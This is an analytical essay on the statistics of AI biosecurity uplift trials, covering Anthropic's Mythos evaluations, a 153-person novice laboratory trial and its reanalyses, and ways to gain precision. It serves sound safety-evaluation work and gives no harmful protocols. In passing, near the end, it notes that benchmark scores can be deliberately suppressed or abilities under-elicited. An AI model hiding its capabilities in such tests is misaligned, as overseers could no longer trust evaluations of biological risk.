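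If each participant has a probability p of producing such a plan, the probability that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%. For n participants, the formula is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten people, this gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26%, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four.

Researchers who study drug side effects often use the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper bound at 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. For ten people the rule gives 30%, but the exact formula is better in small trials.

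| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the true rate | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 5% | Chance of seeing none if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Mythos 5 teams) | 45% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 (Mythos Preview participants) | 26% | 60% | 11% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | practically zero |
| 299 | 1% | practically zero | practically zero |

The trial was therefore reasonable evidence that the model wouldn't let half of such biologists succeed, but it would miss a success rate of one in twenty more often than not. That rate could matter, because if twenty such biologists tried, one would succeed on average.

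Even without a control arm, the 26% upper bound on the success rate with the model also applies to the uplift. Uplift is the rate with the model minus the rate without it, and the rate without it can't be negative. If several people had succeeded, a control arm would have been essential, since some of them might have succeeded without the model.

Anthropic's benchmark was also sensitive in one respect, because a single qualifying plan would have been enough, without statistical significance. But Anthropic had asked for plans that were "substantially uplifted" and "credibly executable", and then reported that none was both "highly uplifted" and "likely to succeed". A plan could meet the first description but not the second. Anthropic probably intended no difference, but a fixed rating for each condition would have removed the doubt.

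The calculation assumes that graders recognise every credible plan. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* asks how thorough the methods of detection were, and the same question applies to graders, who can't test a plan in practice. If they recognised only 80% of credible plans, the bound would rise from 26% to 32%. The graders' detailed ratings could make the result more reassuring. Ten plans that failed at many steps would be stronger evidence of safety than ten that each failed at one, but both results count as zero in ten.

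For Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three attempted a similar exercise, and every plan had at least one critical gap. The 45% bound assumes that the teams were independent, but Anthropic reports that all five settled on the same class of agent. If the model steered every team towards the same approach, the five failures may be weaker evidence than five independent failures, and a user who avoided that approach might have done better or worse.

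One of Anthropic's null results did come from a sample large enough to rule out the company's own benchmark. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and rated it on the 0-to-4 uplift scale. Anthropic had decided to treat top ratings from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three of them, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. No expert gave the top rating. With 13 experts, the upper bound on the share of experts who would give it is 21%, which is below a third. Anthropic didn't select the experts at random, so the bound may not hold for experts in general.

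### When no difference is a warning

In the crop-protection exercises for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, a null result was a cause for concern. If the specialist teams had done much better than the generalists, it would have meant that specialist knowledge was still a barrier the model couldn't remove. The specialists didn't do much better, and after the first exercise Anthropic wrote that access to Mythos 5 seemed to have "nullified the difference" in specialist knowledge.

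This description claims too much. To show that the two groups were equivalent, the whole interval for the difference between them would have to lie within a set margin on either side of zero. A 90% interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the estimate with three teams in each group, and about 2.1 with the two specialist and three generalist teams of the Mythos 5.1 exercise. These intervals are too wide for either exercise to have shown equivalence within a useful margin.

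"Nullified" also implies there was a difference to begin with. No team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead specialists would have been on this task. Graders estimated that without AI tools the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days, compared with the 16 hours the teams had. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, according to Anthropic, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These estimates suggest the model helped everyone, but they don't show that it helped generalists more. Testing that would require four groups, with specialists and generalists each working with and without the model.

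The reading is still a sound basis for a decision. CB-2 concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. To rule that out, a developer would have to show that specialists keep an advantage of at least a certain size, so the lower bound of the interval for that advantage must be above a margin. Neither exercise showed this, and failure to rule out a danger is a reason for caution even when the evidence is far from proving that the danger exists.

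The same rule applies to the scenario trials. A developer that wants to rule out a danger should have to show that it is absent, whether the reassuring result is a high number or a low one. Zero successful plans from five teams therefore provide weak reassurance, and the small gap between specialists and generalists provides none.

Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, mainly because reviewers found it poor at generating new ideas and at strategic judgement. The result for Mythos 5.1 was more mixed. Specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

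### The case for weak tests

Anthropic combines these trials with expert reviews, automated tests and comparisons with earlier models, so it would be unfair to expect each trial to prove safety alone. Even a weak test should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk, and several weak tests whose results agree can change it a lot.

Bayes' rule shows how far a null result should lower the probability of danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that one in five biologists could succeed with Mythos Preview's help and that none could. Zero successes in ten attempts is certain if none could and has an 11% probability if one in five could, so the result lowers the probability of the more dangerous case from 50% to about 10%. If the more dangerous case is that one in twenty could succeed, the same result lowers its probability only from 50% to 37%. Four independent tests with that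 result would together lower it to about 11%.

*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 null results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. The evidence that the treatments had no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and larger trials generally gave stronger evidence. This suggests that reporting how strongly each null result supports the absence of an effect would be more useful than accepting or dismissing them all.

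Anthropic also kept strong safeguards. It applied its CB-1 protections to Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, it also restricted access to advanced biology research in the public versions, although it had judged both models to be below CB-2. A wrong null result does much less damage if the developer hasn't used it to remove protections. Running a trial with 59 or 299 biologists for every model would also be expensive and would teach many people how to approach a dangerous task.

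This is a good defence of the decisions so far, but a weaker defence of the evidence, because weak tests add up to strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Red teaming and uplift trials often use the same helpful-only version of a model, so if that version underperforms, they will all underestimate the released model. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that some of the model's reasoning weaknesses may be more pronounced in the version the red team used. Those weaknesses are among Anthropic's main reasons for placing the model below CB-2.

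Safeguards don't cover every route to misuse either. Anthropic writes that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It doesn't think such states are currently prioritising this. Filters on the public version wouldn't restrict a state that had stolen the model, so in that case the argument for safety depends more on the finding that the model falls short of CB-2.

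In September 2026, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 accepted Anthropic's conclusion but objected to its reliance on so few experts. The numbers also support that objection. None of the three chemistry experts gave the model the top rating, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 63% of such experts giving it the top rating.

More experts would narrow that range without correcting an error that all of them share. The reviewers also suspected that one automated biology test gave the model too small a computing budget to show its full ability. They estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources. If the reviewers are right, the test's reassuring result partly reflects that budget, and repeating the test under the same limit would measure the model's restricted performance more precisely without showing its full ability.

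## The 153-person laboratory trial

Most uplift trials grade written work, but the largest published uplift trial in a physical laboratory, as of February 2026, measured whether beginners could carry out laboratory tasks. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at a research nonprofit ran it in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models.

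Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols. A participant succeeded on the primary outcome by completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

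Participants in the model arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the control arm, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four control participants reported using AI at least once, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to arms, so the training can't explain a difference between the arms.

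Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people assessing their samples did not. The researchers registered the trial before it began and their detailed statistical plan while it was running. Before learning who was in which arm, they replaced the planned z-test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded, and they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They therefore couldn't have chosen either change to favour one arm.

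The main analysis counted all 153 people, including 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided p-value of 0.76. Because there were only nine successes in total, two more in the model arm and two fewer in the control arm would have raised the risk ratio to almost 2.

### How the trial lost its power

The researchers planned for 90% power. They assumed a success rate for each core task based on pilot simulations, allowed for some correlation between cell culture and virus production, and calculated how many people would complete all three tasks.

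| Task | Control arm, assumed | Control arm, observed | Model arm, assumed | Model arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The researchers' assumption about the control arm's success rate in cell culture was almost exactly right, although the paper describes that rate as much higher than anticipated, which may refer to other predictions. In cloning and in virus production, control participants each time succeeded at less than a third of the assumed rate. The researchers also assumed the models would help least with cell culture, where they seem to have helped most.

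Low success rates reduce power because the gap between the arms shrinks faster than its standard error. At the planned rates, the expected gap was 21.6 percentage points, about three standard errors. If the models had doubled a control rate of 6.6%, the gap would have been 6.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors.

The researchers also had reason to suspect that their assumptions might be too high. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% in one arm and 27% in the other. At those rates, the planned z-test would have had about 76% power, and 90% power would have required about 118 people per arm.

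After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power again, using the observed control rate of 6.6%. They give about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the model arm, or risk ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. Recalculating the figures for one-sided tests with 76 and 77 people gives lower values:

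| Success rates, control and model arm | Power given in the paper | z-test, normal approximation | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (plan) | 90% | 91% | about 87% |
| 12% and 27% (forecasters) | not given | 76% | about 70% |
| 6.6% and 17.4% (odds ratio 3) | 73% | 67% | 59% |
| 6.6% and 12.3% (odds ratio 2) | 36% | 33% | 24% |

The published figures for the two odds ratios are closer to what the z-test the researchers first planned would give than to what the Fisher test they used gives. With Fisher's test, the trial would have failed to detect an odds ratio of 2 about three-quarters of the time. With five successes in the control arm, a significant result required at least 13 in the model arm.

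To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, a trial needs this many people per arm:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 250

A two-sided test needs about 320 participants per arm. Fisher's test raises the one-sided and two-sided requirements to roughly 280 and 350. Even the smallest of these designs would require 500 beginners to work in a supervised laboratory for eight weeks.

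Easier tasks alone would not have given the trial enough power if the true effect was modest. If the models multiplied the success rate by 1.4, for example, a trial of this size would have had only about 30% power at the planned control rate of 18.8%. At the observed rate of 6.6%, it would take about 1,300 people per arm to reach 80% power.

### Why the interval is more informative

Hong and colleagues calculated power using hypothetical odds ratios. Researchers who calculate power after a trial sometimes use the effect they observed instead, which is a mistake because the result adds nothing to the p-value. Each p-value corresponds to one value of "observed power". A result exactly on the significance threshold always has observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result has less.

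Their calculation still does not use the results from the model arm. The power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would be the same 36% if 14 people had succeeded there instead of four. Power is the trial's chance of detecting an effect of a given size, judged before the result is known, so it is useful for planning the next trial but not for interpreting this one.

The trial provides evidence against an odds ratio as large as 3, although its power to detect one was a mediocre 73%. That power does not mean there is a one-in-four chance that the trial missed such an effect, because an effect that large fits the data badly. With an odds ratio of 3, the true success rate in the model arm would be 17.4%, and only about one trial in 700 would produce four successes or fewer. The confidence interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the control rate, ends at a risk ratio of 2.62, just below the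 2.65 that corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.

The interval is compatible with the models doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. A developer could count this trial as a pass if it had set its margin at a threefold increase, but not if it had set it at a twofold increase.

The result looks more decisive in percentage points. The model arm's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. That excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters predicted and the 21.6-point gain in the plan. As ratios, however, both predictions are slightly more than a doubling, which is within the interval for the risk ratio. So the forecasters were wrong about how many more beginners would succeed, but may have been right about the proportional increase.

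Percentage points are the better measure of how many additional people could do the work. But the upper limit of 6.9 points applies to eight weeks of work by people with almost no laboratory experience. With more time, more people might succeed in both arms, and the same ratio between the arms' success rates would then mean a larger gain in percentage points.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

The primary outcome used little of the data that the trial produced. Other analyses used more, and most of them favoured the models.

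| Analysis | Result with the models | When the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%; one-sided p = 0.059 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% succeeded, against 62.5%; p = 0.025 | Planned supporting analysis |
| Average time to succeed at cell culture | 6 days shorter; p = 0.02 | Planned, but exploratory |
| Partial success, by a set milestone | Higher in three of four tasks, none significant | Registered in advance |
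| Pooled estimate for a typical task | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | After the results |
| Progress through intermediate steps | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Exploratory, and not among the outcomes listed as planned |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the models helped, and they are based on 95 successes rather than nine. But they describe the same people doing the same task, so they are not three independent findings. The researchers tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the models had no effect on any task and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.059 or lower would be about 22%.

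The result for regular attenders needs some caution because attendance came after random assignment. If access to a model kept struggling participants from giving up, the regular attenders in the two arms would not be comparable. Each arm had 64 regular attenders, which makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is less impressive than it sounds because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a public summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17. It probably counts only the three core tasks, which would have 17 steps between them.

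The count also depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose. For virus production, ten people in each arm reached the preregistered milestone, but the model arm was ahead when the later analysis used an easier cut-off at the same stage. The researchers' statistical model of this progress gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further. This evidence is suggestive, and it would matter if people who get further in eight weeks are also more likely to finish eventually.

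Between the second week and the eighth, participants without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those with the models became less convinced that it had. This is another reason to be wary of participants' own estimates of uplift in exercises without a control arm.

### The upper limit of 2.6

The researchers pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model that assigns each participant a skill level and uses the many successes at easy tasks to inform the estimates for hard ones. For the three core tasks together, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of the same general kind, it estimates 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models help.

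In their discussion, Hong and colleagues describe this as "excluding effects over 2.6X". The primary outcome's interval also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence. That interval comes from the registered analysis of completing all three core tasks, while the limit quoted in the discussion comes from an analysis of a single typical task, chosen after the results were known.

The second limit depends on the five tasks being representative of other laboratory work. Five tasks provide little information about how much an AI model's help varies from task to task, so the result also depends on the prior, which is what the researchers assumed before seeing the data. Three alternative versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates, but they were all fitted to the same five tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the tasks are representative.

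Easy tasks also limit how high the risk ratio can go. In the control arm, 78% of people succeeded at the pipetting task, so perfect performance in the model arm would have given a ratio of 1.29. The maximum for cell culture was 1.81. The Bayesian model uses odds, which have no such limit, but its estimate expressed as a risk ratio still depends on the assumed difficulty of the next task. The same improvement in odds would produce a larger risk ratio for a very hard task.

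A limit for one task also does not apply to a whole project. If a model made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would be almost 2.9 times as likely. In this trial the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so the gains would compound less. Even so, a policymaker should not apply the limit of "no more than 2.6 times" to a complete attack, and the researchers advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

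### The reanalysis of the transcripts

A common explanation for the null result was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work and is hard to learn from text. If that was the obstacle, a better model might not help much. Another explanation was that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case the result would soon be out of date.

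In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations by going through participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concentrated on cloning. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them, a problem that a model should be able to solve on a computer.

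In the model arm, 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had instead counted the 56 of 77 people who requested the correct materials, which gave a success rate of 21% and seemed to show that most of them failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used a workable method.

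This substantially weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation for cloning. But the people who found a correct plan may also have been better in the laboratory, so their 41% success rate might not have held for everyone given a correct plan. If it had held for all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the model arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. This calculation is optimistic, but it shows how much a null result can depend on one kind of error.

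Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the study found, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. A trial with current models could therefore find more uplift, particularly among beginners, who often don't know what to ask. The mid-2025 result is weak evidence that current models provide little help.

However, better advice does not yet prove that results will improve. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan cloning work, measures single written answers, not their effect on experiments. In the control arm, virus production was even less successful than cloning, and correcting the cloning advice would not necessarily help with it. A new trial would have to measure how many people can complete the whole sequence with the corrected advice.

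In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a protection. They draw on their own and their colleagues' years in laboratories. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production, so inexperience remained a considerable obstacle for people working alone in the time allowed.

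### "No uplift" and "underpowered"

The original paper's abstract reports that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. This is more careful than "no uplift", which the title of the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis takes for granted. The abstract's wording is still a little too strong if a doubling counts as substantial, because the interval for the primary outcome includes a doubling. The evidence for a modest benefit comes mainly from cell culture and from unplanned analyses.

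In its summary, Active Site acknowledges that its confidence intervals are wide and gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This interval comes from the Bayesian model, and the summary omits the wider planned interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Readers will therefore think the trial was more precise than its registered analysis shows. Active Site is right that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

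Calling the trial underpowered is also accurate, but it can become an excuse to ignore the results. The data are evidence against a threefold increase in completion of the core tasks and rule out the large absolute gain that experts had predicted. That is more than most trials in system cards have established about practical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post about this trial and a computer-based one, calls the two the most rigorous attempts yet to measure AI biosecurity risk. The design fits that description, but random assignment and blinding protect against bias without increasing the number of successes.

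Hong and colleagues also conclude that there is a gap between how models perform on computer-based tests and how useful they are in a laboratory. When Anthropic asked people to write a plan, those using Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the laboratory trial, scored 2.53 times as high as the control arm. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is much lower, and practical work probably reduces the benefit. But the two figures measure different things in different people, and the interval around the laboratory estimate includes 2.53.

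## Ways to gain precision

Recruiting more people is the most direct way to narrow an interval, but suitable experts are scarce, and a developer may release its next model before a large trial ends. A developer can also learn more from each participant, or combine its data with data from other tasks, models or companies. Zhang and colleagues used several of these methods in their February 2026 study of novices and got a clear answer from only 57 people.

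### The computer-based novice study

All 57 participants described themselves as novices in biology. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between doing one task with only the internet and the next with AI models as well. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long coding or design exercise, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without the models.

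The tasks came from eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Participants had up to 1.5 hours for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise. The ten people who answered questions supplied most of the data. The paper's numbers imply that they gave 394 answers, or about 39 each, and twice as many if the paper counts participants separately for each condition.

Across all tasks, the odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with the models as 4.16 times more accurate, which overstates the gain because that figure compares odds, not accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with the models.

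The result was clear partly because the effect was so large. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is almost six standard errors from no effect, so it would have been significant even if the standard error had been twice as large. The other reason was the design, which collected many answers and compared ten of the participants with themselves.

The interval may still be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues explain how their analysis of participants' comments allowed for repeated responses from the same person, but they don't specify the model behind the 4.16 estimate. If it treated every answer as independent, the interval understates the uncertainty about novices in general, because so much of the data came from ten people.

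### More tasks per person

A single task is a noisy measure of what someone can do, and averaging over several tasks reduces the noise. If each person does k tasks, the standard deviation of people's average scores is:

√(σ_b² + σ_w² ÷ k)

σ_b is how much people's true averages differ, and σ_w is how much one person's scores vary from task to task. Giving each person more tasks shrinks only the second term. The table assumes that σ_b is 10 points, σ_w is 20 points and each arm has ten people.

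| Tasks per person | Standard deviation of people's averages | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 14 points | 19 points |
| 16 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 64 | 10 points | 14 points |
| No limit | 10 points | 13 points |

The first 16 tasks halve the minimum detectable effect, and after that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. *Power contours* (2019), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, plots the combinations of people and tasks that give the same power. Researchers can make up for having fewer people by giving each person more tasks when individual measurements are noisy, but if a single task already measures a person accurately, only adding people will help.

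Right-or-wrong questions are very noisy, so asking each person many of them improves precision. Suppose novices average 10% accuracy and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each person must answer about 36 questions before the standard error of their average is as small as that standard deviation.

Giving each participant more tasks takes more time or makes the tasks less realistic. Anthropic's participants in 2025 had up to two days to write one plan, so 16 plans each could take 32 working days. Shorter tasks would save time, but they would leave out the decisions that connect one stage of a project to the next. The tasks also need to vary, because a model may help with some and not others. In the novice study, people with the models scored 0.413 on one set of questions, against 0.104 without them. On the longest exercise they scored 0.534, slightly below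 the control group's 0.582, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

### Participants as their own controls

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the model. Subtracting one average from the other removes the person's general ability, which is the part that extra tasks can't reduce. If N people each do half of their k tasks in each condition, the standard error of the average gain is:

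√((σ_g² + 4σ_w² ÷ k) ÷ N)

The new term, σ_g, is how much the gain differs from person to person. With 20 people, 16 tasks each and a σ_g of 5 points, the standard error is 2.5 points. Splitting the same 20 people into two arms would give a standard error of 5 points, and reducing that to 2.5 would take 80 people.

The main problem is carry-over. Someone who learns a concept from the model can use it on a later task without the model, which raises the control scores and makes the uplift look too small. Drug trials can wait for a medicine to leave the body, but a waiting period is less reliable here because participants may remember what they learned. Using new questions each time helps, and alternating the conditions stops improvement through practice from favouring either one. In the novice study, carry-over was probably modest, since some participants wrote that they were finding answers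 with the models more than learning the biology.

The design could also have exaggerated the uplift. Participants knew which tasks came with AI, and they could stop when they thought they were making no progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of those answering written questions were paid hourly with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat. This arrangement also gave those participants little reason to persist with a hard question when they didn't have a model.

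Crossover designs suit short questions better than long plans, because someone who has drafted a plan with a model can't draft the same plan afresh without it. A developer would therefore need two equally difficult scenarios, and every participant would learn about both.

### Partial credit and extra graders

A trial needs fewer participants if it records each person's score instead of only whether they succeeded. If scores follow a bell curve and the model shifts them slightly, a trial that records only success or failure needs about 1.6 times as many participants when half of them succeed, about twice as many when 20% succeed, and 4.5 times as many when 5% do.

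Researchers can give partial credit on multiple-choice questions too. For questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to get the right answer. Participants with the models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint on all three benchmarks with such questions.

For laboratory work, researchers can record the last step that each person completed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* analyzed this outcome with ordinal regression, a method for ranked outcomes. The version it used assumes that LLM access multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. That assumption fails if an LLM helps people start but not finish. In that trial, the LLM arm was behind only at the final step of cloning, so partial progress may be a poor guide to completion.

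A second grader removes some noise from each score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum intraclass correlation (here, the share of variation in marks that reflects real differences between pieces of work) of 0.70. At 0.70, a second independent grader reduces the number of participants needed by 15%, and at 0.50 by 25%. Even unlimited graders couldn't reduce it by more than 30% and 50%, respectively. Extra graders are worthwhile when a plan takes days to write and hours to mark, provided enough specialists are available.

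### Skill measured beforehand

If researchers give everyone a short test before assigning them to arms, they can subtract the part of each final score that the test predicted. The remaining variance is σ² × (1 − r²), where σ² is the original variance of the final scores and r is their correlation with the test. A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces the required sample size by only 9%, while 0.5 reduces it by a quarter and 0.7 by about half.

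Performance on a similar task is usually the best predictor, and the *Principles* paper recommends using baseline task performance as one. General ability predicts less. In the 153-person laboratory trial, a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture in the control arm, with an odds ratio of 1.95. If that figure is for a difference of one standard deviation in reasoning, the test explained roughly a tenth of the variation, and adjusting for it would have reduced the required sample by about a tenth.

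Developers could also use information they already have. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) uses language models to turn text and other unusual background data into numerical predictors. The models improved precision in case studies, mainly through this conversion and less through their general knowledge. In an uplift trial, the text might be applicants' descriptions of their laboratory experience.

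Covariate adjustment has little downside, but it helps less in very small trials because researchers must estimate the correlation between the covariate and the outcome from few people. With nine people per arm, adjustment improves precision only if that correlation is above about 0.26. Researchers should choose the test in advance.

### Unequal arms

When both arms have the same spread of scores, equal arms give the most precise difference between means. An uplift ratio is then most precise with more controls than model users, because an error in the lower control mean changes the ratio more. If "±" in Anthropic's 2025 trial means the standard deviation, the best split for Claude Opus 4 would have been about five controls for every two people with the model. Dividing 18 people into 13 controls and five with the model would have improved the ratio's precision as much as recruiting three more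 people. Anthropic's chemical trial instead had more people using the model than controls.

### Pooling across tasks and models

Bayesian pooling uses results from related tasks or models to steady a noisy estimate. Suppose earlier models raised scores by 10 points on average, and the true gains of individual models vary around that average with a standard deviation (τ) of 6 points. A trial of a new model estimates a gain of 22 points, with a standard error of 8. The weight on the new trial is:

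τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²) = 36 ÷ (36 + 64) = 0.36

The pooled estimate is 10 + 0.36 × 12, or about 14 points, with a standard error of 4.8. Without pooling, the trial would need almost three times as many people to reach that standard error.

But if the new model really does add 22 points, pooling has hidden more than half of the jump. This is a serious flaw in a safety test, which is meant to detect when a model differs from its predecessors. A developer could include an upward trend in the calculation and should publish the unpooled estimate beside the pooled one. Participants also change over time. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that comparison over time is "very difficult" because participants six months later are more used to AI.

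Pooling across tasks within one trial, as the 153-person laboratory trial did, avoids the problem of time but still relies on an assumption about how much the model's help varies between tasks.

### Trials shared between developers

Suppose four developers each plan a trial with ten people using their model and ten controls. If they ran one trial with the same 80 people, they could put 13 in each model arm and 28 in a common control arm. The standard error of each comparison would fall by a quarter, and everyone would do the same task under the same conditions.

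The developers would have to agree on a task and a date, and give outsiders access to unreleased models. If the control group performed unusually poorly, all four models would also look more helpful than they are. Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders are well placed to support studies of several models, because no single company has a strong incentive to do so. Their interviewees also expected "huge economies of scale" from shared libraries of tasks.

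The 153-person laboratory trial was a partial example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that this industry body funded the trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit working on pandemic prevention. Staff from six AI companies helped design and run it. But participants could switch freely between three developers' models, so the trial measured the effect of having all of them, and a single company couldn't use the result to decide whether to release its own model.

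### Written answers and laboratory work

The interval around the novice study's odds ratio describes uncertainty about how much the models help with questions like those in the study. Collecting more answers would narrow the interval but would not show what the same novices could do in a laboratory, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

The two studies used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on written tasks rose about 3.5-fold, while the pooled laboratory estimate was a 1.42-fold increase in success, and its uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect. The participants and tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to physical work.

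Part of the explanation may be that experts write benchmark questions and include the relevant details and technical terms. Novices can pass these questions on to a model, but when their own experiment fails, they must first notice what went wrong and describe it. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

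### Benchmarks or fewer, larger trials

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of a well-powered uplift study in the millions of dollars and the cost of developing a benchmark in the tens to hundreds of thousands. Running the benchmark on another model costs a fraction of the development cost.

Participants' time accounts for some of the difference. If everyone in the novice study had used all the time allowed, wages at its rates of $28 and $50 an hour would have come to about $44,000, or twice that if the reported number of participants is per condition. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At $28 an hour, their wages would have been about $630,000, before the costs of staff, materials and laboratory space.

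SecureBio argues that benchmarks are the best cheap and repeatable evidence. Researchers might repeat a large trial once a year, but a developer can run a benchmark before every release. A poor score can also be reassuring if testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. SecureBio acknowledges that answers can leak into training data, that testers may fail to draw out a model's abilities, and that a company could deliberately suppress a score. SecureBio develops benchmarks, so it has an interest in the argument, but benchmarks do cost less than large trials.

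SecureBio calls small laboratory experiments "hardly better than anecdata". That criticism is reasonable when the likely effect is modest, as it seems to have been in the 153-person trial. It would be too harsh for written tasks, where trials with about nine people per arm have detected large effects.

A benchmark cannot replace a trial, because it has no participants and no control arm. Models working alone scored 0.492 on the novice study's molecular biology questions, about twice the 0.253 that novices achieved with AI help. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, novices with the models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The Humanity's Last Exam comparison is weak, because it rests on few answers and some participants had found questions online. But the molecular biology result is enough to show that a model's score can be a poor estimate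 of what people achieve with it.

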